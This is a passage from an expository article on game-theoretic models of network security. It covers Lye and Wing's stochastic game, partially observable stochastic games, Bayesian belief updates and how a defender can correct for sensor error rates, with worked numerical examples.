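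One example is the state "Httpd hacked", in which the attacker has broken into the web server program. The attacker defaces the website and leaves with probability 0.33, installs a sniffer with probability 0.10, and does nothing with probability 0.57. The administrator removes the compromised account and restarts the program with probability 0.67, installs a sniffer detector with probability 0.19, and does nothing with probability 0.14. Lye and Wing then leave out inaction and rescale the remaining probabilities. For the attacker, this gives 0.77 for defacing the website and leaving and 0.23 for installing a sniffer. For the administrator, they print 0.88 and 0.22, which add up to more than 1; the first figure should be $0.67/0.86 = 0.78$. They advise the administrator to remove the account at once instead of continuing to "play" with the attacker.

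The rescaled probabilities, 0.78 and 0.22, are not an equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities, including the probability of doing nothing, make the other player willing to mix, and the remaining probabilities lose this property once inaction is removed. A player who mixes between actions in equilibrium must also expect the same payoff from each of them. The attacker's high probability of defacing the site therefore reflects the administrator's payoffs, just as the attack probability in the server example reflected the defender's. This conflicts with Lye and Wing's explanation that the attacker prefers defacing because a sniffer might be discovered and because defacing does more damage on average.

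The equilibrium also assigns each state a value for each player. Normal operation is worth 210.2 to the attacker and −206.8 to the administrator, who can expect about three and a half hours of discounted recovery work even before anything has happened. The attacker's highest value is 1065.5, in the states where the workstation or the file server has been compromised. The attacker can then copy the data in one step that is certain to succeed, so 999 of this value is the reward for copying it and the other 66.5 comes from what may follow. These states are worth −1049.2 to the administrator. Because 999 is a deliberately high figure for damage that has no repair time, the values are more reliable for ranking the states than for measuring the harm.

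Lye and Wing found one equilibrium and noted that there could be several. They saw this as an advantage over a zero-sum model, because the administrator could learn about another good attack strategy from each additional equilibrium. Having several equilibria is also a problem, because the two players may prepare for different ones. Their evidence that the strategies were useful came from discussions with one of their university's network managers. Their numbers would be difficult to reproduce, because their report gives no discount factor and its diagrams attribute each transition to one player's action, whereas the program requires a probability for every pair of actions.

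The model's greatest simplification is in how it treats what the administrator can see. Lye and Wing acknowledge that the administrator does not know whether there is an attacker and may be unable to observe a compromised account. They represent an unseen compromise as a state in which the administrator has no actions. The calculation fills the empty action set with identical "do nothing" actions and assigns each a probability of about a third.

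When the attacker has a sniffer on the web server and the administrator has no detector, the administrator cannot act, and the state is worth 716.3 to the attacker. With a detector, the same intrusion is worth 148.2, because the administrator removes the sniffer and the account with certainty. An administrator who cannot see a sniffer could still install a detector or rebuild the web server every month as a precaution, but the model's empty action set rules out such precautions in the states where they would help most.

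## What does imperfect information mean in a security game?

The administrator in Lye and Wing's model may not know that an attacker has put a sniffer on the web server. Security researchers call this kind of ignorance imperfect, incomplete, partial or asymmetric information, and they use the same terms for several other kinds.

A player in a security game may lack several kinds of information. One is the opponent's current move, which nobody sees when moves are simultaneous, as in the server game. Shapley's equation already accounts for this through mixed strategies. A player may also not see the opponent's past moves. For example, a defender may never learn which exploits an attacker tried. Or a player may see the state only through signals, such as alerts and log entries, some of which are misleading. Finally, a player may not know the opponent's payoffs or, more broadly, the opponent's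 *type*, meaning the private facts that determine what the opponent wants and can do.

Hidden moves and hidden states are easy to confuse because, when actions never fail, a player who knows the starting state and sees every move can work out the current state. When actions may fail, seeing every move is not enough. A defender who watches an attacker launch an exploit still doesn't know whether it succeeded. In Shapley's discounted game, a defender who always sees the state doesn't need to see past moves, since an optimal strategy depends only on the current state.

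### Imperfect and incomplete information

In textbook game theory, a game has *perfect information* if the players take turns and each sees everything that has happened so far. It has *complete information* if everyone knows the rules, including each other's payoffs. Chess has both, while poker has complete but imperfect information.

Security researchers use the terms "complete information" and "imperfect information" more loosely. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes complete information as, roughly, knowledge of every aspect of the game, which could include the state. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) applies "complete-information" to a game in which both players see the full state, and treats noisy signals and private types together under Bayesian games. *Compact Representation of Value Function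 in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) studies what it calls an imperfect-information game, but says that the attacker "has complete information" because the attacker sees everything except the defender's current move. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), "one-sided incomplete information" means that the attacker always knows everything the defender knows.

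Other work separates the two ideas. The players in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) can see each other's past actions and use them to estimate each other's hidden type. *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications* (Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes uncertainty about the system's state from uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs.

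Below, *imperfect information* means that a player does not see the state or the opponent's past moves, and *incomplete information* means that a player does not know the opponent's payoffs or type. Strictly speaking, simultaneous moves also make information imperfect, but by that definition every game that Shapley considered would have imperfect information.

In the 1960s, John Harsanyi introduced a way to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. Before play begins, each player's type is drawn at random from a known probability distribution, and only that player learns it. The type is then a fixed part of the state that the opponent cannot see. Farooq and Zhu's Bayesian games work this way. The method requires both players to start from the same probabilities, so a defender has to estimate the probability that the attacker is, say, a foreign intelligence service rather than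 a petty criminal, and assume that the attacker would use the same number.

### Adding signals to a stochastic game

A *partially observable stochastic game*, or POSG, keeps the states, actions, payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor of Shapley's model. It adds a probability distribution over the starting state, a set of possible signals for each player, and the *observation probabilities*

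$$Z(o_D, o_A \mid s', a, b),$$

which give the chance that the defender receives signal $o_D$ and the attacker receives signal $o_A$ when the actions $a$ and $b$ have led to state $s'$. At each step the players choose their actions, the game moves to a new state, and each player receives a private signal. Shapley's model is the special case in which both signals reveal the new state and both actions. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses a POSG with separate signals for the two players to model a company network of servers and workstations.

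Players in a POSG generally do not see their payoffs as they accrue. If the defender saw a loss as soon as an intruder began copying data, that loss would reveal the intrusion.

Definitions of imperfect information differ in what a signal may depend on. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) lets it depend only on the current state, so a failed exploit cannot affect the signal unless the modeller adds the attempt to the state. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) also lets the signal depend on the previous state and both players' actions. A failed exploit can then set off an alert on a server that is still uncompromised.

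Because a player may not know the current state, a strategy must in general give a mix of actions for every possible history of the player's own actions and signals, rather than for each state. With two actions and two signals, there are four combinations per step, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

### Why the attacker often sees everything

In a *one-sided* POSG, one player sees the system's state and the other sees only signals. In the version that Horák and Hammar use, the attacker learns the state at the start of each step and afterwards learns what the defender did and which signal the defender received, so the attacker is uncertain only about the defender's current move. In a *two-sided* POSG, both players rely on signals.

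If the attacker's strategy is fixed and known, the defender faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with a hidden state. *Ask the Expert* (2026) trains a defender in this setting against two preset attackers, one that heads straight for the most important server and one that first sweeps through the rest of the network. Unlike the attacker in a game, neither changes its plan in response to the defence. In a one-sided game, the defender still solves a POMDP to find a best response. The attacker sees the state, so it solves an ordinary Markov decision process, as *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target Defence* (2025) sets out.

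Horák and colleagues argue that a defender should assume that the attacker sees everything, because the defender can hardly know what the attacker has learned from infiltrating the network or from an insider. In a zero-sum game, a strategy that limits the defender's loss against an all-seeing attacker limits it at least as well against any less informed one, because the all-seeing attacker can ignore its extra information and act as the other would. This guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games, where an attacker who knows less may choose something that happens to hurt the defender more.

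Hammar adds that the assumption is accurate for insider attacks and gives the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as an example. Those attackers were outsiders, but they had stolen staff credentials and studied the network for months, so they knew a great deal. Another reason for the assumption is computational, since an attacker who sees the defender's actions and signals can calculate exactly what the defender believes.

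It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker who has just broken in can see the whole network, because it still has to explore. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), the attacker at first sees only part of the network and must act to see more. *CyGym* (2025) gives both players probing actions, which change what a player knows without changing the network. Its attacker knows which machines it has compromised but not everything else about them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes attackers who have only a rough idea of the defence, and others who know nothing reliable about it because the defender keeps changing the network or plants false information.

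Assuming that the attacker sees the system's full state makes deception look less useful than it is. Suppose that an attack on a server causes its owner a loss of 10, and that the owner can install an identical-looking decoy at a cost of 2. An attacker who sees the state ignores the decoy, so the owner's total loss rises from 10 to 12. An attacker who cannot tell the two apart hits the real server only half the time, which reduces the expected total to 7. A defender who plans for the attacker who sees everything would therefore not install the decoy. In Horák and colleagues' model of an intruder moving through a network, some deception remains possible because the defender can move a *honeypot*, a trap that detects intruders, at every step. The attacker knows where the honeypot has been but not where the defender is placing it now.

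One-sided models can also favour the attacker too much by hiding all its past actions from the defender. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, point out that a player may be able to detect the opponent's actions, and they study a turn-taking version in which all actions are public. In that version, the better-informed player may reveal its private information by acting on it. For example, an intruder who goes directly to the payroll database reveals that it knows where the database is.

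### Belief and how a signal changes it

A defender who cannot see the state can assign a probability to each state, given everything the defender has seen and done. These probabilities are the defender's *belief*, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability of state $s$.

Suppose that the defender takes action $a$ and then receives signal $o$. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state $s'$ is the probability that $s'$ and $o$ occur together, divided by the total probability of $o$. To find the probability that they occur together, the defender adds up all the ways in which it could happen. The game was in some state $s$, the attacker chose some action $b$, the two actions led to $s'$, and the defender then received $o$. If $\pi_A(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the attacker chooses $b$ in state $s$, the new belief is

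$$\mu'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s,b} \mu(s)\, \pi_A(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, Z(o \mid s',a,b)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s,b} \mu(s)\, \pi_A(b \mid s)\, P(s'' \mid s,a,b)\, Z(o \mid s'',a,b)},$$

where $Z$ now refers only to the defender's own signal. The formula uses the old belief, the latest action and the latest signal, but nothing earlier. The defender can therefore forget the million possible histories and remember only the current belief. In a one-sided game, as Hammar explains, the defender's strategy can depend on the belief alone and the attacker's on the belief and the true state.

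Suppose a server is known to be clean at the start. An attack on it succeeds half the time, and a compromised server stays compromised while the defender only watches. In each step, a sensor raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the server is compromised and a false alarm with probability 0.1 if it is clean.

Suppose the attacker attacks with probability 0.2. Before any signal arrives, the server is compromised with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. After an alert, the belief in a compromise is

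$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47.$$

If the attacker attacks with probability 0.6, the belief starts at 0.3 and the same alert raises it to $0.24/0.31 \approx 0.77$. The table also covers the cases where there is no alert or a second step follows.

| Defender's belief that the server is compromised | Attack probability 0.2 | Attack probability 0.6 |
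|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After a step without an alert | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| After an alert | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| After an alert, then a step without one | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| After two alerts in a row | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In both columns the first alert multiplies the odds of a compromise by 8, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.1. The sensor's error rates determine this factor, but the odds before the alert depend on how often the attacker attacks. The probability of a compromise after the same alert therefore differs between attacker strategies.

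### Finding the belief and the strategies together

The defender needs to know the attacker's strategy to form a belief, but the attacker chooses a strategy in response to how the defender will act on that belief. Suppose the server game lasts one step. After the signal, the defender can rebuild the server at a cost of 5, which removes any intrusion. An intrusion that survives costs the defender 10, so rebuilding is worthwhile when the belief is above 0.5. Each attack costs the attacker 2, and the attacker gains 10 if the intrusion survives.

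A defender who expects attacks with probability 0.2 has a belief of 0.47 after an alert and leaves the server alone. An attack then earns $0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3$ on average, so the attacker should always attack. A defender who expects attacks with probability 0.6 rebuilds after every alert. An intrusion then survives only if the sensor misses it, so an attack earns $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10 - 2 = -1$ on average, and the attacker should never attack. In both cases, the defender's response makes the original expectation wrong.

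In equilibrium the attacker attacks with probability 2/9, or about 0.22. The defender's belief after an alert is then exactly 0.5, which makes the defender indifferent about rebuilding. The defender rebuilds after an alert with probability 0.75, so the expected payoff from an attack is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.75) \times 10 - 2 = 0$ and the attacker is indifferent too. This is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which means that each player's strategy is optimal at every point in the game given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.

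Bayes' rule cannot be applied when a player sees something that should have been impossible, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* resets the player's belief to the one held at the start of the game. The problem cannot arise with the alerts above, because a clean server and a compromised one can each produce either signal.

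The defender can use the same update when the attacker's type is unknown. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to be cautious, attacking with probability 0.2, or aggressive, attacking with probability 0.6. The hidden state now consists of the attacker's type and the server's condition. An alert has probability 0.17 if the attacker is cautious and 0.31 if the attacker is aggressive. A single alert therefore raises the probability that the attacker is aggressive from 0.5 to $0.31/0.48 \approx 0.65$, and the probability of a compromise from 0.2 to 0.67.

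### When a clean-up may have failed

A failed action is easy to handle when every player sees the resulting state, because the player who took it can try again. A defender who sees only signals about the state may not notice the failure.

Suppose that the server is certainly compromised and that a clean-up works with probability 0.8. If the attacker does not return, four things can happen in the next step:

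| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up worked | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Clean-up failed | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If there is no alert, the intruder is still there with probability $0.04/0.76$, or about 5 per cent. If there is an alert, the clean-up has failed with probability 2/3, and otherwise the alert is false. An alert could also be caused by a new attack. If the attacker tries again with probability 0.6 after a successful clean-up and before the next signal, an alert is due to a failed clean-up with probability 0.39, a new intrusion with probability 0.47 and a false alarm with probability 0.14. The defender might want to respond differently to each, for instance by rebuilding the server after a failed clean-up but closing the point of entry after a new intrusion.

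A second clean-up reduces the chance that the intruder remains from 0.2 to 0.04 if the two attempts fail independently. As with repeated exploits, a second attempt doesn't help if the first failed for a lasting reason, such as a hidden back door that survives every clean-up.

Checking whether a clean-up worked can use up a turn. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) describes a widely used simulated network in which a defender can run an action called Neutralise on a machine. One of the possible signals for a machine indicates only that the defender has performed this action. The defender can use a separate action, Analyse, to find out whether the machine is compromised. Analyse leaves the attacker's access unchanged, so it is useful only for improving later decisions.

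### Beliefs about beliefs

In a one-sided game, only the defender is uncertain about the state, and the attacker can compute the defender's belief. If the attacker cannot see the defender's alerts, it can no longer compute that belief, even if it sees everything else.

In the earlier example, the server is attacked with probability 0.2. An attacker who has just compromised it may want to steal data at once if the defender is suspicious, and wait if not. The defender believes the server is compromised with probability 0.47 if there was an alert and 0.02 if there wasn't. The attacker doesn't know which case holds and assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which is a belief about the defender's belief. To predict whether the attacker will hurry, the defender must in turn consider what the attacker believes. After an alert, the defender assigns probability 0.47 to facing an attacker who is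 80 per cent sure there was an alert, and 0.53 to facing one whose attack failed or never happened and who gives the alert a probability of only 0.1. After ten steps, the attacker has 1,024 possible sequences of alerts to consider.

If the attacker also receives private signals about the state, neither player can reconstruct the other's belief. *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting hierarchy of beliefs. Both players may start with the same belief about the state, but their beliefs diverge as they receive different signals. Each then needs a *second-order belief*, which is a joint belief about the state and the opponent's belief. The second-order beliefs also diverge, so each player needs a third-order belief, and so on without end. A player cannot safely ignore the higher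 orders, because the opponent's next action may depend on them.

In some games, each player can work out what the other believes. Horák and Bosanský, in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, make this possible by making all signals public, although each player has a hidden part of the state. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) applies this idea to a network in which the defender has a belief about the attacker's part of the state and the attacker has one about the defender's. Other games let players form beliefs only from information they both have. Li and colleagues consider such shared beliefs unrealistic in most practical settings, and an intruder does seem unlikely to receive exactly the same alerts as the security team.

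Their own method does not need a shared belief. Each player keeps a belief about the state and a list of strategies the opponent might be using, and updates the probability of each strategy after every signal. This stops the chain at the first level. But because the player does not know the opponent's belief, it has to use its own to work out what each candidate strategy would do. It may therefore reject the opponent's true strategy, even when that strategy is on the list, and settle on another whose predictions happen to fit the signals better.

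## Can a defender correct for a sensor with known error rates?

A defender who forms a belief about the system's state has to estimate the attacker's strategy and update the probability of each state after every signal. A simpler approach is to act only on the latest signal and adjust the mix of actions for the sensor's errors. If the defender knows the error rates, this adjustment takes a few lines of algebra, and under some conditions it completely removes the harm the errors cause.

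### Apparent and true strategies

Shiva, Roy and Dasgupta (2010), in *Game theory for cyber security*, proposed a defence system that would use a game model to choose responses to attacks. They thought many existing security products were ad hoc and coped badly when the situation changed. The model would be a stochastic game in which the players cannot see the state reliably. Shiva, Roy and colleagues (2011), in *A stochastic game model with imperfect information in cyber security*, analysed and simulated such a game. They wanted to relax Lye and Wing's assumption that both players know the current state.

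A poster on the same work, *A Stochastic Game Model with Imperfect Information in Cyber Security*, describes a zero-sum game in which the defender relies on a sensor that sometimes indicates the wrong state. The defender knows the sensor's error probability and calculates a fixed strategy before the game begins. Shiva and colleagues show that a defender who follows the strategy meant for perfect information does not reach the Nash equilibrium, and that the attacker's payoff can then be higher. In their simulations, the defender also did better by allowing for the errors.

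An example with two states shows one way to allow for the errors. In each state the defender can defend or not, and the attacker always knows the state. The defender's *apparent strategy* gives the probability of defending after each reading of the sensor. The *true strategy* gives the probability of defending in each actual state. Suppose the sensor mistakes state 1 for state 2 with probability $\alpha$, and state 2 for state 1 with probability $\beta$. If the defender defends with probability $x_1$ after reading "1" and $x_2$ after reading "2", the true probabilities are

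$$\begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\alpha & \alpha \\ \beta & 1-\beta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the matrix contains the probabilities of the two readings in one state. An attacker who knows the state but not the reading cares only about $d_1$ and $d_2$, because these are the chances of meeting a defence.

The defender can therefore work out the best true strategy, as if the sensor were perfect, and then look for an apparent strategy that produces it.

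### Inverting the matrix

Suppose the best true strategy is to defend with probability 0.3 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. Each true probability is an average of the two apparent ones, so it lies between them.

Subtracting one row of the matrix equation from the other gives

$$d_2 - d_1 = (1-\alpha-\beta)(x_2 - x_1),$$

so errors shrink the difference between the defender's behaviour in the two states. To compensate, the apparent probabilities must be further apart than the required ones.

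The correct apparent strategy comes from inverting the matrix:

$$x_1 = \frac{(1-\beta)d_1 - \alpha d_2}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{(1-\alpha)d_2 - \beta d_1}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

If both error rates are 0.1, this gives $x_1 = 0.25$ and $x_2 = 0.75$. Averaging these two numbers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the required 0.3, and swapping the weights gives the required 0.7. The table compares the results of three apparent strategies at these error rates.

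| Apparent strategy | After reading "1" | After reading "2" | Truly in state 1 | Truly in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.340 | 0.660 |
| Matrix used without inverting it | 0.340 | 0.660 | 0.372 | 0.628 |
| Inverted matrix | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.700 |

Applying the matrix without inverting it is worse than making no correction, because the matrix averages the required probabilities once and the sensor's errors then average them again.

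### What the errors cost

With a small change, the single-server example from the earlier sections can show how much a defender loses by ignoring sensor errors. Suppose the server has a 50% chance of holding sensitive files each day. The defender loses 9 from an uninspected attack when the files are there and 1 when they are not. As before, an inspection subtracts 1 from the defender's payoff and catching an attack adds 3. The attacker knows whether the files are there, but the defender relies on an inventory tool that is wrong one time in ten. Nothing that happens on one day affects the next.

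With a perfect tool, the defender would inspect with probability 0.75 when the files are there and 0.25 when they are not. These probabilities make the attacker indifferent between attacking and waiting. The defender loses 0.75 and 0.25 in these two cases, or 0.50 a day on average.

A defender who uses the same probabilities with the faulty tool actually inspects with probability 0.70 when the files are there and 0.30 when they are not. The attacker now always attacks on days with files, which costs the defender $9 \times 0.30 - 2 \times 0.70 = 1.30$ on average. On the other days the attacker waits, and the defender loses 0.30 on needless inspections. The average loss is 0.80, so a 10 per cent error rate raises it by 60 per cent.

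A defender who inverts the matrix inspects with probability 0.8125 when the tool indicates files and 0.1875 when it does not. This returns the true probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and the loss to 0.50. A defender who corrected in the wrong direction, inspecting with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, would lose 1.04, which is more than twice the loss with a valid correction and more than the loss with no correction.

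A sensor with errors can be as good as a perfect one because an optimal defender would have acted at random anyway, and the errors supply some of the randomness. This holds for any number of steps if each error is independent of everything that has happened so far and the attacker does not see the readings. In each state, a defender who uses a valid correction then takes each action with the same probability as a fully informed defender would, whatever the history of play. Every possible course of the game is therefore as likely as it would be with the fully informed defender, so the corrected strategy limits the loss to the same value against every attacker.

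The defender can't do better than this with a noisy sensor. A fully informed defender could imitate the sensor by deliberately garbling the true state, and so get any benefit the noise provided. The two games therefore have the same value.

The same algebra can correct a player's record of the opponent's actions. In *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (2010), players repeat a game and respond to how often the opponent has used each action so far, a process called *fictitious play*. They sometimes misread those actions, but can estimate their error rates. Suppose an attacker attacks in 5 per cent of steps, and the defender's sensor misses a fifth of attacks and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the other steps. The defender will record attacks in $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5$ per cent of steps. Subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by $1 - 0.2 - 0.1 =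 0.7$ recovers the true figure of 5 per cent. The paper proves that play converges to the equilibrium under mild conditions when each player has two actions.

Using the matrix to estimate how often the opponent takes each action requires a long record, because a short run of readings can give an estimated frequency below zero. With more readings, the estimate approaches the true frequency, which must lie between 0 and 1. More data doesn't help when the defender is choosing an apparent strategy, because the formula itself may give probabilities outside that range.

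### When the correction asks for impossible probabilities

The inverted matrix can give a probability below 0 or above 1. In the server example, this happens once the tool's error rate exceeds 0.25. At 0.25, the defender already inspects whenever the tool indicates files and never otherwise, so the two responses cannot be made any more different. At an error rate of 0.4, the formula gives probabilities of −0.75 and 1.75.

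Replacing these with 0 and 1, the nearest possible values, works poorly. The defender would then inspect on only 60 per cent of the days with files and lose 1.40 a day on average, compared with 0.75 if they ignored the tool and inspected with probability 0.75 every day. The best strategy is to inspect whenever the tool indicates files and with probability 0.375 when it does not. The defender then keeps the inspection rate at 0.75 on days with files, when mistakes cause large losses, and accepts a rate of 0.625 on other days. The average loss is 0.69 a day, so the unreliable tool still helps, but the defender can no longer match the 0.50 of the fully informed game.

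For the required probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 in the two-state example, the correction is possible up to an error rate of 0.3, if the rate is the same in both states:

| Error rate | After reading "1" | After reading "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The limit on correction depends on the strategy as well as the sensor. If the defender must always act in state 2 but only sometimes in state 1, no correction exists for a sensor that ever mistakes state 2 for state 1. To act every time in state 2, the defender would have to act on both readings, and would then also act every time in state 1. This restriction is serious in security, where the right strategy is often to always clean a machine known to be compromised.

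The restriction can be drawn in a unit square, with the probability of defending in state 1 on one axis and in state 2 on the other. Each point in the square is a possible true strategy. The strategies that a defender can produce from the readings fill a parallelogram inside the square. Its corners are the four rules that use no randomness, namely always defend, never defend, defend only on "1" and defend only on "2". Its area is $1-\alpha-\beta$, as long as this is positive, so the parallelogram covers 80 per cent of the square if both error rates are 0.1 and 20 per cent if both are 0.4. If the error rates add up to 1, the sensor gives no information and the parallelogram shrinks to the diagonal, where the defender defends with the same probability in both states.

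Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, study this geometry for a single decision-maker facing chance instead of an opponent. They call a rule that uses only the current reading *memoryless*, and the behaviour it produces in each true state an *effective policy*. With more states and actions, the effective policies are still a limited subset of the policies available to a fully informed player. Finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A defender whose correction fails therefore faces a difficult optimisation problem even without accounting for the attacker's responses.

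### Five states

Real networks have more than two states, and a sensor can then be wrong in several ways. Let $K(o \mid s)$ be the probability of reading $o$ in state $s$, and let $x(a \mid o)$ be the probability that the defender takes action $a$ after that reading. The probability of the action in state $s$ is

$$d(a \mid s) = \sum_o K(o \mid s)\, x(a \mid o).$$

If there are as many readings as states and the matrix $K$ has an inverse, there is exactly one candidate for $x$, and it is valid if none of its entries is negative. With more readings than states, there may be many valid corrections, but with fewer, the defender cannot achieve most true strategies. For example, if two states always give the same reading, the defender has to behave identically in both.

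Shandilya and Shiva (2015), in *A network security game model*, considered how to fill in a larger matrix of this kind. *On a Generic Security Game Model* (2018) presents a version of the model in which an administrator deals with a user who may be harmless or malicious. In the game's five states, the user is outside the system on the internet, is logged in with low privileges, is logged in with high privileges, is trapped in a honeypot, or has carried out a successful attack. Because of faulty sensors, the players may be wrong about which state they are in.

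Shandilya and Shiva spread the errors over the other states according to the *Euclidean distance* between sensor outputs, which is the straight-line distance between them when plotted as points. If the sensors measure two quantities and their outputs in two states are (2, 3) and (5, 7), the distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. This is plausible because states that look alike to the sensors should be easier to confuse. Such a rule might make the chance of each mistake inversely proportional to the distance. If a sensor is wrong with probability 0.1 and two other states lie at distances of 1 and 4, it would then report the nearer state with probability 0.08 and the farther one with probability 0.02.

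The effect of sensor errors depends on which states the sensor confuses as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose the administrator wants to intervene with probability 0.1 when the user is outside the system, 0.2 when the user has low privileges and 0.8 when the user has high privileges. If the sensor misreports the low-privilege state 10 per cent of the time and the administrator ignores this error, the probability of intervening in that state will be 0.19 if the sensor reports "outside" instead, or 0.26 if it reports "high privileges".

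How often two states are confused depends on how much their outputs vary, as well as on the distance between their average outputs. States with very different averages can still be hard to tell apart if the outputs vary a great deal. The distance also depends on the units. If one sensor counts failed logins and another measures traffic, switching from megabytes to kilobytes makes the differences in traffic a thousand times larger. A modeller would need to put the measurements on a common scale, and preferably check the resulting probabilities against recorded mistakes.

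Each of the five states also has its own set of actions, so an administrator who misreads the state may choose an action that is impossible or pointless in the true one, such as removing high privileges from a user who never had them. *On a Generic Security Game Model* handles this by giving the players a separate set of perceived actions for each set of states they cannot tell apart. The inversion above also needs a rule for what happens when a player tries an action in a state it was not meant for, because without one the probabilities in the formula do not refer to the same action.

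Shandilya and Shiva numerically simulate one example game to show how to use the model to evaluate the players' rewards and find their preferred strategies. The simulation does not test the distance rule. Testing the rule would require readings from real sensors in known states. Shandilya and Shiva also give conditions for choosing strategies when several attackers may collaborate.

### When the attacker knows about the errors

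A valid correction protects the defender only on average over the sensor's readings. An attacker who can see the readings can wait for the bad ones. Suppose the attacker in the server example has access to the inventory tool, which is again wrong one time in ten. When the files are there but the tool fails to show them, the corrected strategy inspects with probability only 0.1875, and the defender loses an average of 6.94 if attacked. Averaged over all combinations of state and reading, the defender's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

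The defender can reduce this loss to 0.75, but only by ignoring the tool and inspecting with probability 0.75 every day. Inspecting less often when the tool shows no files reduces the loss slightly on the nine days in ten when the tool is right. On the tenth, the attacker can see the mistake and exploit it, which adds more to the loss than the defender saved on the other nine. In this example, the tool is useless to the defender once its error rate exceeds 1/12. If its readings were secret, the tool would be as good as a perfect one, even if it were wrong one day in ten.

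This rules out the correction in the one-sided games that Horák and Hammar study, where the attacker learns each signal before the defender acts on it. A defender who relies on the correction must also protect the sensor's output from an intruder, who may well read the logs of a compromised machine.

Errors that persist over time can have the same effect even when the readings are secret. Suppose nine in ten inventory tools are always right and the rest are always wrong. The error rate averaged over all tools is still 0.1, and the defender may use the corrected strategy without knowing which kind is installed. An attacker who observes past inspections will gradually notice that a server with a bad tool is inspected on the wrong days. Once the attacker knows which kind of tool the defender has, it can infer the reading from the server's state. The average loss then rises to 0.95, the same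 as if the attacker could see the readings.

The correction also assumes that the reading depends only on the state. Many intrusion detection systems respond to attacks as they happen, so an alert is more likely when the attacker attacks than when the attacker waits. The probability that the defender defends then depends on the attacker's choice as well as the state. This can help the defender, who will defend more often when it is useful. However, the fully informed strategy is no longer the right target, because it is designed for a game in which the defender has no warning of the current attack.

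In several of these cases the defender can gain by remembering earlier readings. The tool with an error rate of 0.4 was too unreliable to correct from a single reading. If the defender could read it eleven times in a day, with independent errors, the majority reading would be wrong with probability about 0.247, just below the limit of 0.25. A valid correction would then exist, and the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50. Repeated readings do not help if the tool is permanently faulty, so the defender has to compare its readings with other evidence, such as past inspection results.

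If the state can change between readings, a simple majority is no longer enough, because old readings may be out of date. The defender must weigh each reading by how likely the state is to have changed since, as the belief update does. Müller and Montúfar note that a finite memory can be treated as an extra part of the state, which turns a rule with memory into a memoryless rule in a larger model. With unlimited memory, the states of the model become beliefs, and no algorithm can always find the best strategy for an endless process.

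Kamhoua, Fu and colleagues study a game in which the attacker knows what the defender has observed and can interfere with the sensors. Each state of the game contains the true situation, which only the attacker knows, and the defender's current belief. The defender chooses which sensors to query and which action to take. They compute a strategy that reaches the defender's goal with probability one, even under the worst sensor attacks the model allows.

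## How is a game solved when the defender acts on a belief?

Shapley's method gives each state a value, but a defender who cannot see the state cannot look up its value. In a one-sided zero-sum game, a close substitute is to give each belief a value. Value iteration then works on beliefs much as it does on states. The new difficulty is that even two states allow infinitely many beliefs.

### A game over beliefs

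In a one-sided game, both players know the defender's belief $\mu$. Future payoffs and transitions depend on the past only through the current state. Two histories that leave the defender with the same belief therefore lead to games with the same value.

Let $V(\mu)$ be the value of the game that starts from belief $\mu$, let $\pi_D(a)$ be the defender's mix of actions in the current step, and let $\pi_A(b \mid s)$ be the attacker's, which can differ from state to state. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove that

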